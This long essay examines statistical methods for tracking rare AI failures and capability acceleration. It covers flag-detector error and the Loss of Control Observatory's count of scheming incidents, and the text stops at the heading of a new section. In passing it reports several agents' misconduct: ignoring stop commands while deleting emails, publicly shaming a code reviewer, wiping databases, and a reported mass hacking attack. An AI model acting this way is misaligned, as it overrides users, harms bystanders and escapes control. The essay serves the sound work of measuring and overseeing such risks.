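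Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, combined samples from many degrees of bias to estimate how often a children's-story model writes text that is very hard to read. For the rarest outcomes, this gave much narrower intervals than about 4 million direct samples did. But doubling the length of the sampling runs changed some of those estimates by almost their full size, and the researchers claim only that the estimates are likely to be of the right order of magnitude.

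Other researchers estimate rare failure rates by extrapolation. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) blends the word probabilities of a safe model with those of a version that no longer refuses harmful requests. As the blend moves towards the safe model, the logarithm of the compliance rate falls in a nearly straight line. The researchers measure this line where compliance is common and extend it to estimate the safe model's rate.

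The test used harmful prompts that the safe model had refused 100 times in a row. The task was to predict which of them the model would fulfil at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method matched direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer runs. This shows that the method ranks prompts well, but it doesn't show that its estimated rates are accurate.

A commenter on the post explained how the extrapolation could go wrong. Suppose a safe model calls the user a "numbskull" once in a million responses and a "buffoon" once in 100,000, while the less safe version only ever uses "numbskull". The line would then predict one insult per million responses from the safe model, when the true rate is about 11 per million.

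Reichherzer and colleagues tested a similar method, ALE, against direct counts. Their main example is a model trained to write code that compares passwords securely. Both before and after the training, the model failed so rarely that 2,000 runs usually included no failures, so the developer couldn't tell whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs to settle this by direct counting.

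ALE reverses the effect of the training until failures are common, then collects about 1,000 labelled responses. It calculates the slope of the line from the word probabilities of the failures. Across 41 test cases with rates down to a few in 100,000, 37 of its estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count. The worst misses on longer programs were estimates five times too high and eight times too low. All the tests used one small model and short pieces of code.

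Importance sampling from the same responses was sometimes far worse. On one task, its estimate was nearly 80 times too low because the less safe version hardly ever wrote the faulty programs that the safe version did.

### Can these estimates detect a change between models?

Getting within a factor of three is impressive for a failure that occurs once in 50,000 trials, and it is accurate enough to decide whether a danger is negligible or urgent. Comparing two models is harder because it combines the errors in both estimates. ALE's estimates were typically scattered around the direct counts by a factor of 1.8 on short pieces of code and 2.4 on the longer programs. If the errors for two models are independent, their estimated rates would have to differ about fivefold on the short pieces, or elevenfold on the longer programs, to be significantly different. These thresholds may be somewhat lower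 in reality, because part of the scatter comes from noise in the direct counts.

Reichherzer and colleagues measured four of the longer tasks at one earlier and one later stage of the same safety training, so these tasks provide a direct check. The decreases below are calculated from their published rates.

| Task | Fall in failure rate, direct count | Fall according to ALE |
|---|---|---|
| cwe_347_0 | 13-fold | 11-fold |
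| cwe_329_0 | 33-fold | 125-fold |
| cwe_326_1 | 80-fold | 52-fold |
| cwe_400_0 | 153-fold | 94-fold |

ALE found every fall, and three of the four estimates were within a factor of two. But these were very large improvements, and an error of a factor of two could hide a doubling or make one appear where there was none.

The tail forecasts are less suited to comparisons. Jones and colleagues used them to choose which of two models would write the more dangerous test queries for a fixed budget. Their choices were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the true risks differed by more than a factor of 100, they were correct 79% of the time. Some of the error should cancel between two model generations, since the usual bias towards overestimating depends mainly on the sample sizes. But Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis suggests that the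 rest depends on the shape of each model's tail, which a new round of training can change.

Liu and colleagues' method has no such bias, so an evaluator can reduce its error by averaging repetitions. A single repetition is no use for comparisons, because the standard deviation between repetitions was 2.07 in 100,000, larger than the rate itself. The version described above was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling, so detecting a doubling from 1.24 in 100,000 would still take about 940,000 samples per model, instead of 1.9 million.

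The method does have one advantage for tracking failures over time, which is that its samples can be reused if the definition of a failure is later widened. When Liu and colleagues widened their definition of a toxic story after collecting samples, the best version of the method gave an estimate within about 1% of the direct estimate. Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate that was 58% too low, because its samples had concentrated on stories that fit the original definition.

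An evaluator therefore still needs direct counts to report a change in a rare failure, unless the rate changes by roughly tenfold or more. The indirect methods can reduce the number of trials needed by showing which prompts and failures are worth testing hundreds of thousands of times. Before using an indirect method to compare models, the evaluator should test it on pairs of models whose failure rates are already known, including some pairs whose rates differ only by a factor of two.

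## When does a rise in detected failures mean that failures have risen?

Counting a rare failure can mean checking hundreds of thousands of responses, far more than people can read. Developers therefore use a detector, often another language model, to flag conversations that seem to contain a failure. When failures are rare, the detector's false flags can easily outnumber its correct ones.

Suppose 100 out of a million conversations contain a real failure. The detector catches 90% of these (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations (its false-positive rate). It raises about 1,090 flags, 90 real and 1,000 false. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

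| Situation | Real flags | False flags | All flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 | 8% |
| True failures double | 180 | 1,000 | 1,180 | 15% |
| False-positive rate doubles | 90 | 2,000 | 2,090 | 4% |
| Sensitivity halves | 45 | 1,000 | 1,045 | 4% |

Doubling the number of true failures raises flags by only 8%, while doubling the false-positive rate nearly doubles flags even though the model hasn't changed. Chance alone could plausibly explain the 8% rise, since the p-value for two counts of this size is about 0.06. An increase in the false-positive rate from 0.100% to 0.109% would produce the same rise.

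Common failures are much easier to track. If 5% of conversations contained a failure, the same detector would raise about 46,000 flags, 98% of them correct. If failures then doubled, the number of flags would nearly double.

A published flag rate means little without the detector's false-positive rate. If OpenAI's deception monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of honest responses, about 100 of its roughly 170 flags on o1 would be false.

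### Correcting for known error rates

If the evaluator knows the detector's error rates, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests gives an estimate of the true failure rate. Let p be the true rate, s the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and q the share of conversations that the detector flags. Flags come from real failures and harmless conversations, so

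q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the example, q is 0.00109, f is 0.001 and s is 0.9. The formula gives 0.00009/0.899, or about 100 failures per million conversations, which is correct. If flags rise to 1,180 per million, the formula gives about 200 failures per million.

The formula is weak because its numerator is the difference between two almost equal numbers. Suppose the evaluator estimated the false-positive rate by running the detector on 20,000 conversations known to be harmless, and it flagged 20 of them. The exact 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from 0.06% to 0.15%. The formula gives about 530 failures per million at the lower end of that interval and a negative number, which the evaluator has to read as zero, at the upper end. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no failures to five times the true number.

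More traffic wouldn't narrow that range, because the uncertainty comes from the test of the detector. To keep the error from that test within 50 failures per million in either direction, the evaluator would need to run the detector on about 2 million conversations known to be harmless. Even then, chance variation in the 1,090 flags would leave an interval of roughly 30 to 170 failures per million.

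If the false-positive rate is the same for two models, it cancels when the evaluator subtracts one flag rate from the other. The estimated change in the failure rate is then the change in q divided by s − f. The evaluator can therefore track changes without knowing the exact false-positive rate, but that rate must stay almost perfectly constant.

### Reviewing flagged and unflagged conversations

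People can read 1,090 flagged conversations. If failures have doubled and people read every flagged conversation from both models, they will confirm about 90 failures for the old model and 180 for the new one, a difference far too large to be chance. If only the false-positive rate has doubled, they will read 2,090 conversations from the new model and still confirm about 90 failures.

Reviewers can also read a random sample of the flags, though this gives a less precise estimate. If they confirm 17 of 200, the share of real flags is between 5.4% and 13.2%, so the full set contains between about 60 and 145 real failures. The sample has to be random because reviewers would naturally open the most alarming cases first, and those are more likely to be real.

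Reviewing only flagged conversations doesn't reveal how many failures the detector misses. In the example, it misses 10 among almost 999,000 unflagged conversations. A random sample of 1,000 of these will almost certainly contain none, and by the rule of three, finding none is still consistent with up to about 3,000 missed failures. Showing that there are fewer than 100 takes a sample of about 30,000 with no failures in it.

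Human error causes the same problem as detector error. If reviewers mistake 1% of harmless conversations for failures, they will report about 300 failures in that sample of 30,000, even though the expected number of real failures is 0.3. A second reviewer should therefore check every failure the first one reports. The problem is smaller among the 1,090 flags, where the same error rate adds only about 10 false confirmations to the 90 real ones.

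Most detectors give each conversation a score and flag those above a cut-off, so reviewers can sample more efficiently by reading many conversations just below the cut-off, where misses are most likely, and fewer of the rest. They then weight each failure they find according to the share of its group they read. If they read half of a group, each failure there counts as two. They still need to read some conversations with very low scores, in case the detector misses a whole type of failure.

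Another way to measure sensitivity is to plant known failures in the traffic. If the detector catches 180 out of 200, its sensitivity is between 85% and 93%. This estimate applies only to failures like the planted ones, which may be more obvious than those in real use.

### Measuring the detector again for each model

A detector's error rates depend on the text it classifies, so a new model can change them even if the detector stays the same. Suppose a new model more often explains why it is refusing a dangerous request, and the detector mistakes some of these explanations for dangerous advice. If the false-positive rate rises from 0.10% to 0.12%, the detector will produce about 200 extra flags per million. An evaluator who applies the formula with the old rate will estimate 322 failures per million instead of 100, and report that failures have more than tripled.

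A drop in the detection rate can also hide a real increase in failures. If failures double from 100 to 200, but the new model's failures are subtler and the detector catches 45% of them instead of 90%, the number of correct flags stays at 90 and the total number of flags hardly changes.

The evaluator should therefore repeat the human review for each new model. It helps to mix conversations from both models and hide which model produced each one, because reviewers who expect the new model to be worse may judge it more harshly. Including some conversations from earlier reviews shows whether the reviewers' standards have changed.

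Developers also improve their detectors, and a better detector will find failures that the old one missed. To avoid mistaking this for a rise in failures, the developer can rescore the old model's stored conversations with the new detector. If privacy rules require the developer to delete those conversations, it will need to run both detectors on the same current traffic for a while before retiring the old one.

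### Failures per user, per conversation or per task

Even a perfect count of failures can rise because people use the model more. The example below uses invented numbers to compare two months of an AI agent's use.

| Measure | Earlier month | Later month | Change in failures per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 1,000 | 6,000 | – |
| Users | 1 million | 2 million | 3 times as high |
| Conversations | 10 million | 30 million | twice as high |
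| Tasks | 20 million | 120 million | unchanged |
| Actions by the agent | 100 million | 1.2 billion | half as high |

The number of failures has risen sixfold, which matters to anyone responsible for the total harm. Each user's risk has tripled because users now give the agent many more tasks. But the agent fails as often per task as before, and since tasks now involve twice as many actions on average, it fails half as often per action. A headline that failures are up sixfold and a company statement that the agent has become more reliable could both be true.

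To find out whether a model has become more likely to fail, an evaluator should usually compare failures per task on tasks of the same type and length. Greater autonomy complicates this comparison, because an agent that no longer asks for approval has more chances to do something its user didn't want. That added risk comes from how people deploy the agent, and belongs in an estimate of harm even if the model's tendencies haven't changed.

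A change in the mix of tasks can also raise the overall failure rate. Suppose the model fails on 20 in 100,000 coding tasks and 1 in 100,000 other tasks. If coding grows from 10% to 30% of its work, the overall rate rises from 2.9 to 6.7 per 100,000, although the rate for each kind of task is unchanged. The evaluator can correct for this by calculating the overall rate for both periods with the same mix of tasks, as epidemiologists do with age groups when they compare death rates between populations with different age distributions.

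### The Loss of Control Observatory

Outside researchers can't see how many tasks people give to commercial models, so they have to count failures in other ways. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for evidence of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. The UK government's AI Security Institute funded the project, now known as the Loss of Control Observatory.

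The search returned 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model removed clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then rated the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9, and 895 posts scored at least 5. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

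The count also includes "scheming-related" behaviour, such as openly disobeying a user. In one incident, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while ignoring several commands to stop. In the highest-rated incident, which scored 8, a volunteer rejected an agent's code for matplotlib, a widely used Python library, and the agent responded by publishing a blog post that shamed him.

Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32 (p ≈ 10^−12). Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first filter grew 1.7-fold, and the number expressing a negative reaction to AI grew 1.3-fold.

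### What could explain the 4.9-fold rise

The significance test makes random day-to-day variation an implausible explanation for the rise. Repeated reports of famous cases are also unlikely to explain much of it, because the researchers merged reports of the same incident. They counted the email incident once, although 112 posts described it.

The merging was imperfect. The researchers manually split five posts about the coding service Replit into five incidents, although by their own descriptions two of the posts concern the deletion of one production database, two concern one wiped codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of several agents' mistakes. A few errors like this would barely affect a fivefold rise.

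A constant false-positive rate can't explain the rise either. If all 65 detected incidents in the first month were false positives, the same error rate would produce about 111 among the 53,449 filtered posts of the last month, well short of the 319 detected.

But the false-positive rate may have changed. Only about 0.5% of the filtered posts scored 5 or more, so even a scorer that correctly rejected about 99.5% of unsuitable posts could have produced the entire count by mistake. On 52 posts that the researchers selected, the scorer's agreement with human experts was 0.77, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.70 between the two experts. That is good agreement, but even a perfect result on 52 unsuitable posts would rule out only false-positive rates above about 6%.

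The study doesn't report a human review of a random sample of the 698 incidents, or of the rejected posts. A review that compared early months with late ones would show whether the scorer's errors had changed. For example, posts about coding agents may have become more common over the winter, and the scorer may rate them as more credible than screenshots of chatbots.

The cut-off matters too, because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counted. According to the scoring instructions, scores of 7 to 9 should reliably indicate trends, but only 30 incidents scored that high. The researchers don't report whether incidents scoring 7 or higher became more frequent.

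Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that increased discussion of AI doesn't explain the trend. In their statistical model, incidents grew by about 47% a month. After they controlled for the daily numbers of scheming-related and negative posts, the growth was still about 27% a month, so discussion accounted for roughly 40% of the trend. Allowing for uneven daily counts raised the p-value to 0.006, but the result remained statistically significant.

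These controls measure how much people talk about AI, not how much they use it. Several popular agents came out during the study, including OpenClaw, the agent framework involved in the email and matplotlib incidents. If people gave agents five times as many tasks in the last month as in the first, incidents would rise about fivefold even if the failure rate per task and people's willingness to report stayed the same. People could easily run many more tasks without posting much more about AI.

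Users may also have become more willing to post evidence as agent failures became a popular topic. The controls account for some of this, but not for a shift from general complaints to screenshots of what the agent did.

The researchers acknowledge that wider deployment, heavier use and changes in reporting could all have contributed to the rise in reports, and that their method can't reliably track models' propensity to scheme. The rise doesn't show that any model became more likely to misbehave on a given task. The study is much stronger evidence that these behaviours occur in ordinary use, since a single authentic transcript is enough to show that.

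### The July 2026 count

The Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the June figure, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), which cites findings shared with the *Guardian*. Digital Trends' *A new watchdog is tracking when AI goes rogue* (2026) and the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* give the same figures, but neither independently confirms the count, because Digital Trends relies on the *Guardian* and the OECD's entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage.

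More than 300 incidents in July is roughly 10 a day, about the same as in the last month of the original study. If the method hasn't changed, reported incidents must have fallen by around half between March and June before rising again. Eastern Eye (2026) reports more than 1,600 incidents for 2026. If that total runs to the end of July, the average is about 230 a month, which makes June unusually quiet, so comparing July with June alone exaggerates the rise.

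Publicity may have contributed too. Digital Trends also describes a July attack in which about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Users who read about the attack may have been quicker to notice problems of their own and post about them.

The Observatory believes that its count is too low because it includes only incidents that people post on X. Eastern Eye reports that software developers posted most of this year's cases. A low count can still show a trend if the share of incidents that people post stays constant. But if that share rises from 1% to 2%, the count doubles without any change in how often AI systems fail.

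Totals differ widely between databases. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents in May, June and July combined, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). That database relies heavily on news reports, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues say tend to leave out technical failures that injure nobody. Neither total is an estimate of all failures, so an evaluator shouldn't combine the two into one series.

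### Developers' estimates from real conversations

Developers know how many users and messages they have, so they can calculate the rates that the Observatory can't. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

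The rate per user for psychosis or mania is seven times the rate per message, because someone who sends many messages in a week is counted if even one shows such signs. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, 0.07% is around 560,000 people. These figures measure distress among users rather than failures by the model. To calculate a failure rate, OpenAI would also need to know how often ChatGPT responded badly.

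OpenAI warned that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly. Under the correction formula, if a detector flagged 0.01% of messages and had a false-positive rate of 0.005%, about half of its flags would be false. If the false-positive rate then rose to 0.015%, the share of flagged messages would double without any change in users' mental health.

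Outsiders can't check an estimated failure rate from the percentage alone. For each model generation, a developer could publish the number of conversations, the number flagged, and how many flagged and unflagged conversations people reviewed, with the number confirmed as failures in each group. Readers could then calculate the failure rate and its uncertainty, and see whether a reported rise came from the model, its use or the detector.

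## When does a new model mark a change in the trend?

A developer's new flagship model usually scores higher than the last one, so a higher score alone is not evidence that progress has sped up. An evaluator needs to compare the new score with the trend, a line fitted through earlier models' scores and release dates. Suppose a capability index has risen by 14 points a year and a developer releases a model every three months. The trend predicts that the next model will gain 3.5 points. If it gains 9.5 points, it is 6 points above the trend.

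Models don't fall exactly on the trend line. Suppose eight earlier models scatter around it with a standard deviation of 2 points. The prediction for the ninth then has a larger standard error, about 2.5 points, because the line itself is uncertain. If the standard deviation is known, the new model would have to lie about 5 points above the trend for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If the evaluator has to estimate it from the same eight models, the threshold rises to 6.2 points.

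A 6-point gap could still arise in several ways. The table shows how far above the old trend successive models would lie in each case, ignoring noise.

| What happened | 1st model | 2nd model | 3rd model | 4th model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first score was a fluke | +6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The developer made a one-off advance and kept it | +6 | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| The developer made the advance and also doubled its pace | +6 | +9.5 | +13 | +16.5 |

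The first model looks the same in every row, so only later models can show whether the slope has changed.

### Two slopes and a breakpoint

The usual way to measure a change of pace is a two-piece linear fit:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − t₀)

Here t is the release date and t₀ is the breakpoint, the date when the slope may change. The slope is b before the breakpoint and b + c after it, and the two lines meet at t₀. The slope ratio, (b + c)/b, is 1 if the pace hasn't changed and 2 if it has doubled.

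The ratio can depend heavily on the breakpoint, especially near the end of the data. If the newest model came out only two months after the breakpoint, releasing the same model one month later would cut the late slope by about a third.

Trying many breakpoints also produces false alarms. If the evaluator fixes a single breakpoint in advance, a test at the 5% level finds a change of slope 5% of the time when there is none. If the evaluator has a long series of scores and searches the middle 70% of it for the most striking breakpoint, that rate rises to about 18%. It would be higher if neighbouring breakpoints didn't use almost the same data. To keep the false alarm rate at 5%, the evaluator has to require a z-score of about 2.5 instead of 1.96. An evaluator who places a breakpoint just before a model because that model looks impressive is also searching, even if they fit only one pair of lines.

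### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The model's *System Card* (2026) was the company's first to track a slope ratio. Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, require further action if automated AI research compresses two years of progress into one. A slope ratio of 2 would be a sign of this if it lasted and AI had caused it.

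Anthropic adapted its index from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI built on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Both indices use item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness α, and the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The fit finds the values that best match all the known scores. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Few models and benchmarks appear in both sets, so Anthropic warns that its scores aren't comparable with Epoch's.

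Anthropic's trend includes only models that beat all their predecessors, each in its best configuration, so it has few data points. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, so they did little to narrow the estimate of its score.

To calculate error bars, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and took the range that held 95% of the results. The error bars show how much a score depends on particular benchmarks, but they probably understate the uncertainty because any two samples share most of their benchmarks. If the index were a simple average of independent benchmarks, results from these samples would vary only half as much as results from entirely new sets of benchmarks, so the error bars would need to be twice as wide. Anthropic describes no such correction, and it calls the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty.

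The company also ran a walk-forward check. For each earlier release, it refitted the index using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. This is a good test for false alarms, but the history is too short to rule out a high false-alarm rate. The trend included eight models through Claude Opus 4.6, the previous flagship. If the first three set the trend line and none of the other five looked like a break, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45%.

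Anthropic fitted the two lines three times, with the breakpoint at a different one of the three models before Mythos Preview each time. The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, but a single new model determined almost all of that later slope. Publishing the whole range was better than picking one value. But the range leaves open whether the pace roughly doubled or more than quadrupled, and the fit can't distinguish either from a one-off jump. Anthropic said it did not know whether the faster trend would continue.

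### Did AI cause the acceleration?

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, mainly because staff who used it daily found that it was far from able to replace researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic also gave four reasons for denying that the steeper slope reflected a twofold acceleration caused by AI.

First, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. The people involved said in interviews that they had no significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence but also the part it can least support publicly, because the details would reveal sensitive research. It gave external reviewers more detail than it gave the public.

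The second reason is that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects help from earlier models, while the threshold concerns what Mythos Preview can do for its successors. Anyone can check this reasoning and, later, the successors' scores. The reasoning doesn't show that the earlier models contributed little, only that any contribution they made would be evidence about them rather than about Mythos Preview.

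Anthropic's third argument concerns productivity. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but research also needs computing power for experiments, so progress speeds up by less. Anthropic estimated that doubling the speed of progress would take a productivity gain of roughly 40-fold, about ten times the gain it observed. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, that power must be about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress 1.3 times. With a power of 0.4, the same gain would speed it up 1.7 times, and a gain of less than sixfold would double it. Anthropic did not publish the figure it used, so outsiders can check only the arithmetic.

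Anthropic followed up on several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution and found that the contributions were smaller than claimed. In some cases, a person had specified the approach and the model had carried it out. Anthropic admits that investigating only the positive claims biases this evidence, and outsiders have no list of the claims to examine.

Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's earlier risk report, from February, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other complaints, METR said the staff survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about risk. A similar survey on Mythos Preview had 18 participants, one of whom thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher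 or engineer.

### What later models showed

Anthropic announced its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, nine days after Mythos Preview. According to its system card, Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 index points above the line through the eight earlier models, within the error bars of the historical trend. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the same line. The line rises 13.6 points a year, so Opus 4.7 was about one month ahead of the trend and Mythos Preview about five.

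Opus 4.7's result is weak evidence against a lasting change, because the model came too soon for its developers to have had much help from Mythos Preview. The slope ratio also excludes Opus 4.7 because it scored lower than Mythos Preview. Leaving out such models makes sense for tracking the best available capability, but it discards evidence about whether a developer's advances carry over to its other models.

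By autumn, Anthropic was reporting a sustained acceleration. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times. METR then estimated 1.9 times, a higher figure because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. All three estimates rely on Anthropic's data and overlapping sets of models, so they do not independently confirm the acceleration.

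METR used 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and about 15 staff interviews to estimate how many times faster Anthropic's index has grown since October 2025 than it did before. The data include three unreleased models, whose training finished between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The estimate's 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8. The whole interval is above 1, so within METR's statistical model, the index has accelerated. The interval also includes 2, so it is unclear whether the pace has doubled.

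The choice of analysis adds uncertainty beyond the interval. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate any ratio that uses those years as the baseline. The index may also overstate real improvement because it measures tasks whose answers are easy to check. Overall, METR judged the speed-up to be about 2, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible.

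METR looked for other explanations before attributing the acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If AI supplied 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This best estimate of AI's own effect is below 2, although the uncertainty easily includes 2.

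Staff surveys can't establish whether a new model has changed the trend. In October, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. If the speedup in overall progress equals that multiple raised to a power, the power of 0.19 implied by Anthropic's April reasoning would give a speedup of 1.6 times, while a power of 0.4 would give 2.7 times. According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because employees put little effort into their answers.

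Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, the assessment is an improvement on April, when the public had only Anthropic's own account of why its models had improved.

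METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic's August risk report that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's researchers also considered that the public version of the report "overall understates the level of acceleration," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that, from her reading, Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say by how much. He promised an analysis of where the company stands against its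 policy "in the coming weeks" (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

### Other claims of acceleration

The best-known claim about the industry as a whole comes from Epoch AI, which found that the top score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Many models have been released since the breakpoint, so this claim has much more support than the Mythos Preview slope had in April. The slope before the breakpoint is less certain than the one after it, because Epoch advises caution with estimates from before 2023.

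Epoch AI compared eight types of curve, from a single straight line to faster forms of growth. In the two-line version, a breakpoint is worth adding only if it lowers the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises each extra parameter. A breakpoint adds two parameters, its date and the change in slope, so with 20 independent data points it has to reduce the squared error by at least 26%.

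That protection weakens when the data points aren't independent. In one version of its data, Epoch fills in a value for every day between record-setting models. With 700 daily values, a reduction of only 2% would satisfy BIC, even though there are no more models than before. Epoch's main conclusions held across all four versions of the data, which is reassuring, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of models, not days.

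Epoch AI has since described the trend differently. It reports that the top score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In this account, a second, faster line of models overtook the first, whereas in the earlier one a single trend sped up five months before reasoning models came out. Both accounts fit a change in 2024, but they imply different causes, and the date alone isn't enough to choose between them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* adds that real accelerations may be gradual, with no single breakpoint.

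METR's January estimates of how fast task horizons double depend on the start date. The doubling time was 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. All three calculations include the models since 2024, so they don't show three successive accelerations. Choosing a start date implicitly treats it as a point where the trend changed, but if growth had sped up smoothly, every later start date would also give a shorter doubling time.

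The speed-up was already visible in METR's original work, but *METR Time Horizons* notes that only six data points supported it. Epoch AI looked for a breakpoint in METR's series and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, much less than the more than twofold difference between 196 and 89 days. Changes to the tasks may explain part of the gap, because METR's January revision steepened the trend by lowering the horizons of the oldest models and raising those of most newer ones.

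In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute also revised its estimate of the trend in AI models' cyber capabilities, but said it was too early to judge whether the trend had changed. That was sensible, because a few new models can establish little about a trend.

### How many later models does a claim need?

The number can be calculated for the example at the start of this section, with eight models on a trend of 14 points a year, a new model every three months and a scatter of 2 points. The evaluator fixes the breakpoint in advance, knows the scatter, and can fit either two joined lines, as Anthropic did, or two separate lines, which allow for a one-off jump between them. The second and fourth columns show the smallest true slope ratio that each method would detect 80% of the time.

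| Models after the breakpoint | Detectable ratio, joined lines | Ratio that joined lines give after a one-off jump of 6 points | Detectable ratio, separate lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.7 | none |
| 2 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

Joined lines mistake a one-off jump for a change of slope, though they seem to need fewer models than separate lines. After a single jump of 6 points with no change in the underlying pace, they give a ratio of 2.7 with the first model and 1.9 with the second. Separate lines avoid this mistake, but they need three models after the first surprising one, or about nine months of further releases, to show reliably that the pace has doubled. They need five later models to show that it has risen by half.

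Releasing models more often doesn't shorten the wait much, because the precision of a slope estimate depends on the time the models span. If the same four models came out one month apart, fitting separate lines would reliably detect only a ratio of at least about 3.2. The three unreleased models in METR's data finished training within a few months of each other, so they add less information about the slope than three models spread over a year would. An evaluator needs to wait longer if they have to search for the breakpoint or if their models scatter more widely around the trend.

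Until then, an evaluator can report how far the model is above the trend, in points and in months of progress, and leave open whether the slope has changed. If the indicator measures a dangerous capability, the high score may justify new safeguards immediately, because the model is just as capable whether or not the next one continues the trend.

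## How can many indicators be watched over time without constant false alarms?

Suppose an evaluator tracks 40 independent indicators and tests each one at the 5% level whenever a developer releases a model. If nothing has changed, the evaluator will still report two changes per release on average, and at least one change 87% of the time (1 − 0.95^40). Real indicators are often correlated. Two coding benchmarks, for example, tend to rise and fall together. The average is still two when indicators are correlated, but the false alarms cluster, so many releases have none and others have several.

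Checking one indicator repeatedly also produces false alarms. A team that runs a fresh test every day at the 5% level can expect about 18 false alarms a year. If the team adds each day's results to the earlier ones and retests the combined data, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% after five tests, 19% after ten and 37% after a hundred.

### Correcting for many tests

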